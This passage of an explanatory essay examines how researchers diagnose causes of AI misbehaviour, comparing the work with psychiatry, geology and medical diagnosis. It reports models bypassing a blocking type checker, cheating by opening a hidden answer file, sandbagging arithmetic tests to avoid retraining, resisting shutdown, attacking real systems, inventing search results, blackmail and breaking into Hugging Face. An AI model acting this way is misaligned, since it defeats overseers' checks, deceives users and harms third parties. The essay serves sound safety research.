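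Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI's teams found "the culprit", which was giving too much weight to conversations that users had liked. This could be true and still leave out most of the explanation. Suppose the primary reward signal scores a candid answer 5 points higher than a flattering one, and three changes each shift the balance towards flattery by 2 points. With any one change the candid answer still leads by 3 points, with any two it leads by 1, and with all three the flattering answer leads by 1.

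Testing each change alone would find nothing wrong. After the release, removing any one of the three would restore the candid answer, so three teams that each removed a different change could each claim to have found the cause. Each change would be responsible for 100% of the failure by the measure that gave shares totaling 200% in the earlier example. By contrast, separate bugs like those in Claude each do harm when tested alone, if the test is sensitive enough, but removing one leaves the harm done by the others.

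## What can be tested in an AI system and not in a patient

An engineer who suspects that it took three changes together to make a model flatter people can test the model with every combination of those changes. Psychiatrists can't return a patient to the month before the first symptoms and see what happens without the cannabis or the stress. Researchers can do something close to that with a language model, and some have developed this into a method for finding out why a model did something it shouldn't have.

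### How an investigation works

*Model Incrimination* (2026), by Aditya Singh, Gerson Kroiz, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, sets out model forensics, a method for investigating whether a model's worrying actions are misalignment or a mistake. The researchers built six environments, each a simulated job with files and tools, in which models sometimes take such actions for reasons that are not obvious. In one, a model gets round a check that blocks its work. In another, it deliberately fails an easy arithmetic test.

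Investigators first reproduce the incident, using the full record of messages and a copy of the files as they were at the time. If the model had used live websites, they may need another language model to imitate the sites' responses. They then read many runs, including the chain of thought, and list possible explanations. They use each explanation to predict what the model would do if one aspect of the situation changed. They make that change, run the model many times and compare how often the behaviour occurs with and without it.

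A model picks each word partly by chance, so the same prompt can lead to different actions and one rerun is not enough. If a model misbehaves in 13% of runs, there is a one-in-four chance that ten reruns will show no misbehavior. Even with 13 failures in 100 runs, the true rate could plausibly be from about 8% to 21%.

The edits can mislead too. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a later post by the same team, warns that an edit may remove only part of the factor, accidentally change something else, or leave in place a second factor that is enough to cause the failure on its own. The team therefore looks for several kinds of evidence that don't share the same weakness.

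AI agents can now do much of this work. In one case from *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), Google's Gemma-3-27B explained a short program that picks random numbers. In 26 of 30 runs, it gave the range of one instruction as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. The program had two inputs named "max" and "min" but did not use them as a maximum and a minimum. When the investigating agent renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake occurred in one run of 30. An agent runs 5 to 15 such experiments per case, at a total cost of $1 to $2. Karvonen and colleagues still expect many of the agent's written explanations to be partly wrong, so they treat only the measured results as established.

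### The model that skipped the repairs

Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model, had to set up a type checker to run before anyone saved changes to a software library. A type checker looks for places where code confuses one kind of data with another. Kimi also had to add a small marker file and save that change. The library was already full of type errors, so the checker blocked the save. Kimi was supposed to fix all the errors first, but in 13% of runs it bypassed the checker.

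Kimi often wrote in its chain of thought that fixing the errors would be a lot of work. The obvious hypothesis was laziness, a tendency to choose whatever takes less effort. If that was right, Kimi should use the workaround less often when there was less to fix. The team reduced the number of errors, and the workaround rate fell smoothly. If Kimi had instead misunderstood the job and believed it should leave the errors alone, it should sometimes have said so when asked about the situation in the third person, but it never did.

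Laziness predicts the smooth decline, but so do some other explanations. Fewer errors also make the job shorter and easier, so a model that tended to lose track during long repairs might show the same pattern. Kimi's remarks about the amount of work support the laziness explanation, but they are not independent evidence, because the hypothesis came from them.

Another of the team's experiments suggests that the third-person answers are also less decisive than they look. *Why did my model do that?*, an earlier post by Singh and Kroiz, describes a test in which Kimi K2 Thinking had to find a secret number using unreliable hints, but could cheat by opening the file that contained the number. When asked after cheating whether this had been legitimate, it said yes about 80% of the time, but it never said yes when asked about the same behaviour in the third person. Kimi could similarly have decided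 during the programming job that the workaround was acceptable, even though it gave the right answer when asked in the third person. In some runs it did write that its own approach was more proper than the user's.

The team then tested whether Kimi knew that the user would object. A model that knew might try to hide what it had done, so the team let Kimi choose between a broad review of its work that would catch the workaround and a narrow one that would miss it. Kimi chose the narrow review no more often after using the workaround than after fixing all the errors.

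This result was weak evidence that Kimi thought it was doing nothing wrong. Kimi may have recognised the test or found the choice confusing. It may also have known that the user would object but been unwilling to hide the workaround, as a lazy employee may be honest when asked. How much the result should count depends on how often the test exposes models that know the user would object. Suppose the initial probability that Kimi knew is 50%. If the test exposes 30% of models that know, a clean result lowers that probability to 41%. If it exposes 95% of them, the probability falls to 5%. To estimate the test's actual detection rate, researchers would have to try it on models known to hide their shortcuts.

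The team concluded that the laziness was real and that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment, but warned that they could easily be wrong about misalignment.

### Deliberate failure or a misread instruction

Some models score badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Singh and Kroiz gave DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o3 easy arithmetic questions, along with a document saying that a model scoring above 50% would not be deployed and would be trained to remove its knowledge of arithmetic. R1 sandbagged in 60.5% of runs and o3 in 31.6%. When the team reversed the rule, so that a low score had the bad consequences, R1 scored below 50% in only 5 of 432 runs, so the questions were not too hard for it.

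R1's chain of thought often showed confusion about what the user wanted. The prompt said the test would determine whether the model could be deployed, and the document said only a low score would allow deployment. R1 sometimes took this as an instruction to do badly, so a deliberate failure that seemed like self-protection against retraining may have been an attempt to do what the user wanted.

The team tried to remove the confusion without telling the models to do their best. It deleted the sentence about deployment from the prompt, marked the rule as a note for developers and lengthened the document so the rule stood out less. Separately, it moved the rule to a log of past edits, with a statement that the rule still applied but the model was not supposed to see it. Combining changes cut sandbagging to 4.2% in R1 and to zero in o3.

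Singh and Kroiz first wrote that ambiguous instructions fully explained the sandbagging in both models. A researcher who had worked on a larger study of o3 objected in the comments. That study had found sandbagging under several prompts that didn't mention deployment, but no significant sandbagging when a high score led to other kinds of consequences. Confusion caused by the deployment sentence can't explain this pattern. One of the post's authors accepted that the data answered this part of the argument and regretted stating the conclusion about o3 so firmly. Confusion might still explain o3's behaviour in the post's own version of the test, but the evidence was inconclusive. Singh and Kroiz had already said they were less sure about o3 because they couldn't read its full chain of thought.

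The critic also argued that researchers can almost always find some set of edits that makes misbehaviour disappear, so finding one shouldn't reassure anyone. The reply was that the edits had been designed for R1 and applied to o3 unchanged, which is a good answer to the charge of searching for a convenient result. But a note saying that the model should not see the rule also implies that the developers want an honest score, and making their wishes clearer could outweigh a real tendency to avoid retraining. The same problem arose with the firm instruction that ended resistance to shutdown. For R1, confusion is the better-supported explanation, though nobody has tried the critic's variations on that model. In o3, confusion and a tendency to avoid the consequences may both have contributed.

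### Several reasons for one action

Testing one factor at a time can miss a cause altogether. In another of Singh and Kroiz's environments, Kimi K2.5 had to improve an email asking investors for money. Among the company's files, it found a legal review showing that the main client was using the company's product to surveil an ethnic minority in Myanmar. Kimi warned the investors in the email in 65% of runs, but never when the team replaced the review with a harmless document.

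Removing the ethically troubling content cut the share of runs with a warning to 35%, about three times the effect of any other single change. When the team removed several possible reasons together, the share fell to about 3%. Two of these reasons, the country and a sign that the company had misrepresented its business, seemed unimportant until nearly the end. The table gives the share of runs with a warning after the team had removed several other reasons.

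| | Company works in Myanmar | Company works in Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of misrepresentation present | 18% | 13% |
| Sign of misrepresentation removed | 19% | 3% |

Changing either factor alone made little difference, but changing both removed most of the remaining warnings. Each could apparently substitute for the other, so an investigator who changed only one at a time would have dismissed both.

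The model's own account would have been a poor guide to why it made the edits. When it had to justify them, it mentioned protecting investors in every run with a warning, the law in 97% and ethics in 84%. Yet a statement that investors faced no risk lowered the rate only to 54%. When asked to rank its reasons instead, the model most often put human rights first, which agrees better with the experiments.

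The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses a design better suited to such combinations. It varies 12 factors independently and estimates statistically how much each affects the rate of unsanctioned behaviour. If each factor has two settings, there are 4,096 combinations. Testing them all on a model would be expensive but possible, whereas no clinical trial could have 4,096 treatment groups.

### When repeated runs fail differently

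Investigators look for a cause that explains many runs, but a model may fail in a different way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how consistent models' errors are. They gave a model the same question at least 30 times in most experiments and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is a tendency towards the same wrong result, and variance is the scatter between runs. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes the same error every time and 1 if all of the error comes from variance.

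Suppose a question has four options and the right answer is A. In one version of the calculation, each answer is written as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for the others. The error is the average squared distance between the model's answers and the right one. The squared distance between the model's average answer and the right one is bias², and the average squared distance between the model's answers and their average is the variance.

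| Answers in ten runs | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B every time | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| A four times, B six times | 1.20 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.4 |
| A four times; B, C and D twice each | 1.20 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.6 |

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Errors became less consistent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, so the team also split the runs on each question at their median length and compared the two halves. The longer runs were still less consistent, although their accuracy was about the same. In the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy.

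They conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The models they tested were the leading ones of summer 2025, according to Anthropic's summary of the work. Much stronger models have since replaced them, so the tests are a weak basis for such a forecast.

A high error-incoherence score also can't rule out a consistent motive behind a rare failure. For a failure that either happens or doesn't, this version of the measure equals one minus the failure rate. Kimi's workaround, which appeared in 13% of runs, would score 0.87, or mostly incoherent, even though it had a recognisable cause and became less common as the number of errors fell. A model that deliberately sabotaged its task in one run out of a hundred would score 0.99. This doesn't undermine the finding about longer reasoning, because accuracy barely changed there.

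*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines failures that need different remedies. It predicts that most of the scatter comes from attention decay, in which the model makes less use of earlier text as its reasoning grows. This would explain why long runs are less consistent, but it still needs testing. In other cases, the model has registered the relevant considerations but weighs them wrongly, and more training in the developer's principles might help.

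If runs differ, "What caused the failure?" can mean either why the model fails at a certain rate or why one particular run failed. These questions can have very different answers. In the secret-number test, Kimi K2.5 cheated in 6 of 99 runs. Singh and Kroiz took the opening paragraph of one of those six, in which the model had written about the rules and limits of the task, and let the model continue from there. It then cheated in 25 of 29 runs. The original run therefore ended in cheating largely because of an opening that the model had produced by chance. The overall rate of about 6% must come from the model's training and the task, which are the only causes that can be fixed.

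Syphilis explains why general paresis occurs at all, but not why only some people with untreated syphilis developed it. Doctors can't rerun an infection to find out how much of that difference was chance. A model can be rerun, but if its runs fail in unrelated ways, its failure rate may have no single cause. Hägele and colleagues found that combining the answers from several runs made errors more consistent, but this helps little with actions that happen only once, such as deleting a file.

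### Copies, edits and training records

| | Patients | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | No two people have the same brain and history | Any number of exact copies |
| Repeated tests | Earlier treatments can leave effects | Every run can start from the same state |
| Inside view | Mostly indirect, or after death | Complete for anyone who has the weights |
| Personal history | Memories and medical records; nobody can replay it | Training records; developers can retrain |
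| How long findings stay relevant | Often decades | Often months |

Researchers can test each exposure on an exact copy of the same AI model and see how that one model responds to each, which group figures can't show. The ketamine experiment came close to this, because each volunteer received both the drug and a placebo, but researchers couldn't induce schizophrenia itself in a volunteer and then reverse it. Years of medication also confound many studies of patients, whereas a developer can return to a copy of the model saved before the training suspected of causing the failure.

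Researchers with access to a model's weights can change its internal activity as well as its prompt. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) study prompts that contain a suggested answer. They train a small added component to alter the model's activity until its predictions match those it would make under a different prompt. The alterations that matter most point to places where the suggestion may be acting, even if the model's reasoning never mentions it. The researchers can then test each place by directly replacing the activity there.

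Observing a model's activity without changing it has been less useful. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 three tools that describe another model's internal activity in words, then had it predict whether a certain edit to the prompt would change that model's behaviour. Claude's predictions were no better with any of the tools than from reading the conversation alone. The descriptions usually included both the edited factor and the behaviour but almost never connected them. With one tool, they included an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect. Brain scans of patients have a similar limit because they also observe activity without changing it.

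With a record of a model's training data, researchers can test a suspected cause by changing the data and repeating the training. Goodfire's *Probe-based data attribution* investigates a harmful behaviour that appeared while the open model OLMo 2 was learning from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Goodfire ranked these pairs by how much they seemed to contribute to the behaviour. It then removed the top 30,000, or swapped the preferred and rejected answers in them, and repeated the training. Harmful responses became less common. Researchers can't run this kind of test for schizophrenia, because they can't remove experiences from a patient's past and repeat the patient's development.

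Researchers can also build cases whose cause they already know. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to the user, so investigators can check their diagnosis against the right answer. They badly need such checks, because a method that always finds a benign explanation may be unable to recognise misalignment. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten worrying incidents for which researchers later found benign explanations. However, methods that succeed on built cases may not work on others. Karvonen and colleagues note that the kinds of tools that failed in their study had worked on models with implanted behaviours, perhaps because narrow training leaves unusually clear traces.

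### Where models are harder to study

Findings about a model go out of date quickly, whereas the link between an antipsychotic drug's potency and its binding to dopamine receptors still holds after half a century. A careful explanation of Kimi K2 Thinking may not apply to its successor, and outsiders can't repeat the tests once a company has withdrawn a model or changed it without notice.

Patients in a trial also know they are being studied, but so do those in the placebo group, so the comparison is still fair. Researchers have no comparable control for a model that recognises a test. In the investor experiment, Kimi K2.5 behaved almost identically whether or not it wrote that the situation might be a test. Singh and Kroiz took this as a sign that it was not adjusting its behaviour to the test. But a model can recognise a test without writing that it has, so the two sets of runs may have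 differed only in what the model wrote.

The chain of thought can mislead in other ways. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites experiments in which models settled on an answer because of a biased question and then wrote a plausible justification for it. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) measured how well four models' stated reasons predicted their behaviour. When a model justified its decision by weighing expected benefits and drawbacks, changing the relevant facts moved the decision in the predicted direction in 59% to 88% of cases. The stated reasons were therefore informative, but often incomplete or wrong.

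In 2026, Anthropic had to withdraw an explanation because it had relied on what its models wrote about their situation. During security exercises, several Claude models attacked real computer systems. Their instructions said that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Because the models often wrote that they were in a simulation, Anthropic first reported that they had apparently believed it. The company later reran the most serious incident, involving Claude Mythos 5, from various points and edited the evidence the model saw. Stronger signs that the systems were real hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the earlier conversation were much more likely to recognise a real system.

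Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. It attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness. The reruns support this explanation much better than the original one, though "biased reasoning" describes the failure without explaining its cause. The company searched its training data back to the Claude 4 series and found no single root cause. Another model had looked better because it stopped its attack once it realised that the target was real, but in most reruns it carried on.

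Even these tests could not fully recreate the incident. In a simulated version, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about drawing conclusions about real systems from this result.

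### Whether human motives apply

Words for people, such as laziness, recklessness and self-preservation, may not describe anything definite in a model. The forensics team's post raises the doubt, credited largely to Jack Lindsey, that there may be no single motive to find, because one part of a network may drive an action while another represents disapproval of it. The underlying model may also influence what the assistant character does in ways the character cannot report. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* similarly attributes much misbehaviour to drives, rules of thumb and motivated reasoning rather than coherent goals. It says the main source is probably training that rewards the wrong things on tasks whose results are hard to check.

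The forensics team tries to avoid the problem by defining a motivation as a simple factor that helps to explain a model's behaviour across many situations. On this definition, calling Kimi lazy means that the effort a task requires predicts when Kimi will take shortcuts. It doesn't assume that Kimi dislikes work. But the claim covers more than one programming job, so it would be wrong if effort made no difference in other situations.

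One objection to comparing AI failures with schizophrenia is that it encourages people to look for human motives. Hallucinations and delusions happen to someone who perceives and believes things, and a psychiatrist can ask that person about them. Anyone who thinks of a model as a patient may take its chain of thought as a report of its beliefs, as Anthropic mistakenly did in its first explanation.

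Explaining a model's behavior as we would a person's can also hide causes that have no human counterpart. When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.5 search results containing false and damaging claims about the company, the model invented different results. In a person, this would look like loyalty or deceit. Anthropic's investigation found that the model had treated the text as a prompt injection (instructions hidden in a document to control a model), which it had been trained to ignore.

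The objection is a good reason to be careful with psychiatric words, but it doesn't affect the causal reasoning that the two fields share. Researchers found the bacterium in the brains of patients with general paresis without needing to know what the patients wanted. Motives can still be useful as hypotheses if investigators test them against other kinds of explanation. Gemini 3.5 Flash often cheated at puzzles, and changes to the prompt did little to stop it. Most of the cheating disappeared when the forensics team made it play against a human, which nobody could have predicted from a label such as "dishonest".

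## How to weigh explanations that each cover part of the evidence

An experiment that changes one factor can show that the factor matters, but investigators often find that two or three factors matter and then have to decide how much to believe each explanation. Geologists faced the same problem in the nineteenth century.

### Several hypotheses at once

In *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses* (1890), the geologist Thomas Chamberlin described how researchers come to believe too firmly in one explanation. They grow fond of an explanation they thought of, as a parent does of a child, then seek out facts that support it and overlook the rest. Calling the explanation tentative doesn't help, because their search for evidence is still one-sided, even if they take longer to reach a conclusion.

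Chamberlin advised investigators to start with every reasonable explanation and develop them all together, so that they would not favour one. He expected some explanations to fail and several to survive. He warned that people who find one cause tend to stop looking, even if that cause played only a minor part.

Chamberlin's example was the origin of the Great Lake basins. River valleys existed before the ice age, and something later blocked their outlets. Glaciers then dug the valleys deeper, and the earth's crust sagged beneath them. Geologists who argued for any one of these causes had good evidence, but Chamberlin thought that none was enough alone. Geologists still had to measure how much each had contributed. That is possible for the depth of a lake if the contributions add up, with so many metres from ice and so many from sagging. It often isn't possible for a yes-or-no outcome such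 as a diagnosis, which is why the shares of different causes could add up to 200% in the earlier example.

Geomorphology Research's *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses* quotes a critic, Johnson, who calls it unrealistic and wasteful to test every possible answer. He says scientists quickly weigh the possibilities and test the best one. His objection is reasonable when each test is a clinical trial with hundreds of patients. It is weaker for language models, because an automated agent can run a set of experiments on one failure for a dollar or two. In either field, researchers can write down an explanation with little effort, even if they can't yet afford to test it.

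In *Strong Inference* (1964), the biophysicist John Platt turned Chamberlin's advice into a procedure. He wanted to know why molecular biology and particle physics were advancing so much faster than other fields. He thought it was because researchers in those two fields routinely listed alternative hypotheses, ran an experiment designed to exclude at least one, and repeated the process with whatever remained. He considered any conclusion insecure unless it excluded something.

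One of his examples is the structure of benzene, a ring of six carbon atoms. Chemists asked whether the bonds around the ring alternate between two kinds or are all equivalent. Replacing two of the ring's hydrogen atoms should give five different products if the bonds alternate and three if they are equivalent. There are three, so chemists could reject alternating bonds some fifty years before X-rays confirmed the answer.

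### When both hypotheses are true

Platt's method of eliminating hypotheses works for benzene because the bonds can't be both alternating and equivalent. But a geologist who said ice formed the Great Lakes and one who said the sagging crust did could both be right. Platt wrote as if all hypotheses were mutually exclusive. If two scientists hold different ones, he said, "evidently one of them must be eliminated".

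Suppose a failure may depend on factor A, factor B or both, and engineers can remove either.

| What is true | Remove only A | Remove only B | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A matters | Stops | Continues | Stops |
| Only B matters | Continues | Stops | Stops |
| The failure needs both | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Either is enough | Continues | Continues | Stops |
| Neither matters | Continues | Continues | Continues |

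An engineer who treats A and B as rivals may remove only A. If the failure needs both factors, it stops, and the engineer wrongly dismisses B. If either factor is enough, the failure continues, and the engineer wrongly dismisses A. Something close to the second case happened with Kimi K2.5's warnings to investors, where two details of the scenario each looked unimportant until the researchers removed them together.

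Platt's logic still works if the list of possibilities is right. The five in the table exclude one another, and the three tests leave only one of them. It is a mistake to list single causes as if they were complete explanations. Listing combinations of causes corrects this, but the number to test doubles with every added factor. Dochtermann and Jenkins (2011), in *Developing multiple hypotheses in behavioural ecology*, accept that decisive experiments are hard to design when causes may interact in complex ways. They recommend alternatives such as factorial designs, which vary several factors in combination, and models that make numerical predictions.

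Statisticians face a related choice between testing one hypothesis against "no effect" and comparing how well several models account for the same data. *Revisiting Chamberlin* (Elliott and Brook, 2007) connects this debate to Chamberlin's method. Researchers comparing models can include one with both causes and check whether it predicts better than the models with only one.

Failures also rarely stop or continue as cleanly as they do in the table. Removing a cause of only a few cases may change the failure rate too little for anyone to notice. Anthropic's routing bug at first affected so few requests that a small test of the fix would probably have shown no improvement. A negative result can rule out a cause only if the test was sensitive enough to detect its effect.

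### A worked example of shutdown resistance

When results are uncertain, investigators can use Bayes' theorem to work out how far to change their minds. They multiply the prior probability of each explanation by the chance of seeing the result if that explanation is true. They then divide each product by the sum of the products, so that the new probabilities add up to 100%.

Suppose a model has interfered with its own shutdown. Investigators consider whether the cause was self-preservation, unclear instructions, or both. They clarify the instructions, and the interference ends.

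| Explanation | Prior probability | Chance that clearer instructions end the behaviour | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation alone | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 7.7% |
| Unclear instructions alone | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 61.5% |
| Both | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 30.8% |

Unclear instructions alone are now the most likely explanation, at about 62%. The combined explanation has fallen to about 31%, and self-preservation alone is at about 8%.

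Now suppose the investigators never thought of the combination. They would start with 50% for each of the other two explanations, and the same result would raise unclear instructions to 89%. No evidence supports the extra confidence. More seriously, they would put the chance that self-preservation played any part at 11%, instead of the 38% they would get with the combination included.

The least certain number is the 0.3 for the combined explanation. It rests on the assumption that a model with a real drive to keep running would often resist even after the instructions became clear. But a firm instruction might outweigh such a drive without removing it. If the 0.3 is raised to 0.6, unclear instructions alone and the combination each have a probability of 47%. The chance that self-preservation plays some part then falls only from 70% to 53%, so the successful fix is weak evidence about whether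 the drive exists.

The investigators would learn more by shutting the model down after it has finished its task, when the shutdown no longer conflicts with its instructions. Suppose the chance that it complies is 0.1 under self-preservation alone, 0.95 under unclear instructions alone and 0.2 under both. If it does comply, the original probabilities in the table become about 1%, 89% and 9%. The probability of unclear instructions alone is again 89%, but this time because a model with a drive to survive would probably have resisted this shutdown.

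Multiplying the results of two tests in this way assumes that nothing else links them. If the model behaved well in both because it recognised them as tests, the second result would add much less evidence.

The probabilities in the table would add up to 100% even if all three explanations were false and the model had, for example, taken the whole situation for a puzzle. If every listed explanation made the result unlikely, the true explanation may be missing from the list. Here the products add up to 0.39, so the result was not very surprising. If they had added up to 0.01, the investigators should have suspected a missing explanation.

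### Occam's razor and Hickam's dictum

Some people would object to giving the combined explanation the highest prior, citing Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are preferable. In medicine, this means looking for one disease that accounts for all of a patient's symptoms.

The usual mathematical defence of preferring a single diagnosis is that two unrelated diseases are less likely to occur together than either is to occur at all. *Diagnostic Parsimony* (Autzen, 2022) shows that this compares the wrong things. Its example is a patient who seems to have bacterial pneumonia but is also coughing up blood, which is unusual in pneumonia and can be a sign of an airway tumour. "Pneumonia" is always at least as probable as "pneumonia and a tumour", even in a 70-year-old who has smoked for decades, because it includes the patients who have both. But a doctor who diagnoses pneumonia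 means pneumonia without a tumour, and mathematics alone doesn't determine whether that is more probable than having both.

Whether a doctor can safely stop at one diagnosis depends on the patient. Suppose a patient's symptoms are ten times as likely with both pneumonia and an airway tumour as with pneumonia alone. If one in 10,000 young, healthy patients with pneumonia also has a tumour, the symptoms raise the chance to about one in 1,000. If one in 20 elderly smokers with pneumonia has one, the chance rises to about one in three. Pneumonia alone is the better guess for both patients, but only the young patient's doctor can safely stop looking for a second disease. Autzen accordingly accepts Occam's razor as a rule of thumb for young and otherwise healthy people, but not for those with several chronic illnesses.

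The opposing rule is Hickam's dictum, attributed to the American physician John Hickam: "a patient can have as many diseases as he damn well pleases". *Not Everything Has a Single Diagnosis* describes an emergency patient with chest pain who was vomiting blood and struggling to breathe. The patient had a collapsed lung, acute pancreatitis and bleeding in the upper gut, not the ruptured oesophagus that the symptoms together suggested.

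It seems uncommon for a patient to have two independent diseases that both cause symptoms. *Hickam's Dictum* (Aberegg, Poole and Locke, 2024) analysed published examples of multiple diagnoses. According to MDedge's *As Populations Age, Occam's Razor Loses Its Diagnostic Edge*, the study distinguished conditions found by accident, conditions the patient already had, diseases linked by cause, and independent diseases that both cause symptoms. About 40% of the multiple diagnoses were causally linked. Newswise reports that independent diseases with symptoms were a rare minority.

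Aberegg and colleagues also examined 220 published case records and found a unifying diagnosis in every one. Unifying diagnoses are probably less common in practice, since journals have reason to choose cases with a satisfying answer. Doctors can also miss a second disease because they already know about the first. MDedge cites evidence that older patients with a chronic illness were 30% to 60% less likely to be treated for an unrelated condition than similar patients without the illness.

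A unifying diagnosis can include several conditions if one led to another. For example, one proposal is that weak NMDA receptors lead to excess dopamine, which leads to psychosis. This explanation would satisfy both Occam's razor and Hickam's dictum, because it has several parts but doesn't require them to occur together by coincidence.

Looking for one cause is the better default when other causes are rare, the symptoms appeared together and a known mechanism could link them. General paresis, in which one infection produced all the symptoms, was such a case.

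Several causes are a better default assumption than one when faults are common, the problems began at different times, or a fix helps only some of the people affected. An AI product that its developer changes every week is more likely to have several faults at once, just as an elderly smoker is more likely than a healthy young patient to have several diseases. When Claude's answers got worse in 2025, the complaints differed between models and hardware platforms, which was a reason to expect more than one bug. But if engineers have made only one change and every request fails from that moment, they should suspect that change first.

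Adding causes can, however, produce an explanation that fits any result. Platt tells of a chemistry professor who explained why a certain bond was longer in one compound than in another. When a student pointed out that it was shorter, the professor explained that just as easily. "It was a combination of factors" can become the same sort of answer, and pluralism of the kind Kendler proposed for psychiatry carries the same risk. A combined explanation belongs on the list only if it makes some results less likely than others. Under the combined explanation in the shutdown example, the observed result had a probability of 0.3, and the explanation became less likely when that result occurred.

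### Automated diagnosis of AI failures

Some researchers now use software to diagnose AI failures, and their systems differ in how many kinds of cause they consider. *TRACE* (Das, Jain and Chadha, 2025) considers only one. It examines models that normally refuse dangerous requests but comply when someone disguises the request as, say, research for a film, and it attributes this to conflicting "beliefs" that the models absorbed from their training text.

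The TraceAlign system searches a collection of unsafe training documents for passages that match the model's answer word for word. It ignores passages that occur more than three times, because common phrases are weak evidence of their source. It then scores each match by adding up how rare its words are in the training text. If the score is high enough, a filter blocks the answer. Its developers also used the score to retrain the model and to steer the model's choice of words.

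On OLMo-2, unsafe answers to such disguised requests fell from 41.8% to 14.6% with the filter alone and to 6.2% with all three defences. That is a large practical benefit, but it doesn't establish why the model complied. Blocking text that resembles a dangerous document should help whether the cause was a training conflict, a gap in safety training or a clever prompt. The search can't compare these explanations because the collection contains only unsafe documents, so every match is to an unsafe document. The score also measures how rare words are, not a conflict between beliefs. To test the causal claim, the team would have to retrain the model without the matching documents and see whether it still complied.

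*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) allows for more possibilities. It describes a system that trains a food-delivery company's customer-service model on its own mistakes. Before using a failure for training, the system checks whether the fault lay with the model, its instructions, a tool, the infrastructure or the judge that marked the answer as bad. Where possible, it replays the conversation while varying the model, the instructions and the tools separately. If it can't isolate the cause, it labels the case "multi-cause or unknown". Sorting failures this way is meant to stop the model from learning to work around a broken tool.

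Over five rounds of training, the share of bad cases on a fixed test of 559 conversations fell from 6.42% to 1.97%. The commercial model that the system was meant to replace had a rate of 4.60%. These figures are for the whole system, and engineers also fixed defects in the surrounding software between versions. Jiang and colleagues compared different ways of training on the corrected mistakes but report no version without the "unknown" label, so the label's contribution is unknown.

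*One Reflection Is Not Enough* (Ma, Chu et al., 2026) cites Chamberlin and Platt as inspiration for SAGE, an AI system that runs its own research projects. When an experiment fails, SAGE proposes three to five explanations and cites evidence for each. A separate critic checks them and scores how serious each problem is. SAGE then uses a fixed rule to respond to the problem with the highest score, for instance by changing the method or redesigning the experiment.

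SAGE obtained usable measurements on 11 of 12 research topics, while a simpler version that wrote a single free-form reflection after each failure did so on 5. Two of the simpler version's failures came from faults in the software around it. Without those two topics, SAGE succeeded on 9 of 10 and the simpler version on 5 of 10. SAGE could also try more kinds of repair, and it had a separate step for programs that produced no measurements. The simpler version could only refine its experiment, and did so at most twice. The result therefore supports the whole procedure, but doesn't isolate the benefit of considering several explanations.

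SAGE still chooses only one explanation each time, and a serious problem isn't necessarily a likely one. It can find coexisting faults only by diagnosing the experiment again after each repair. In one statistics project, it first found that the program had no starting point, then that the conditions the program was meant to compare did not vary, and then that their outputs were identical.

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) lists diagnosing long runs among the open problems for AI agents. The effects of an early misunderstanding may appear only dozens of steps later. Developers may also be unable to tell whether a failure came from a real defect, chance, the environment or a combination of these.

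### Working rules

Investigators should first write down the question they are trying to answer, because the cause they name depends on it. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the evaluator METR examined the agents' motives, while California alleged in a lawsuit that safeguards were inadequate. Both explanations can be correct. Similarly, an engineer who has to stop a failure tonight may name the system prompt as the cause, while a colleague planning the next model names the training that made the current one react badly to that prompt.

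The list of explanations should include combinations of causes and an entry for "something else". For example, GPT-4o's flattery may have come from several changes acting together, which testing each change separately would have missed.

Evidence should count for more when someone has changed the suspected cause and watched the result. A model's own account of its reasons is weaker evidence, as Anthropic found after the attacks by Claude models. Comparisons between groups, such as studies of gut bacteria, are stronger than such accounts, and natural experiments, such as the inheritance of C4 genes, are stronger still. Even a deliberate intervention counts for little if it fails to change the suspected cause, as minocycline seems to have failed to reduce inflammation.

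Each explanation should come with a note of what it fails to explain. Howes and Kapur did this when they limited version III of the dopamine hypothesis to psychosis. For Claude Opus 4.1, the note would mention the runs that still ended in blackmail after researchers removed the sentence about the model's goals, because those runs are the place to look next.

Finally, investigators should record in advance what would change their verdict. Platt suggested asking what experiment could disprove a given theory, and what hypothesis a given experiment could disprove. Howes and Kapur answered the first question for version III, but the subtype hypothesis later allowed for undiscovered types C and D, which makes it much harder to disprove. For an AI model, the record should include the exact version and settings, since the verdict may not hold after the next update.

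### Acting before the cause is known

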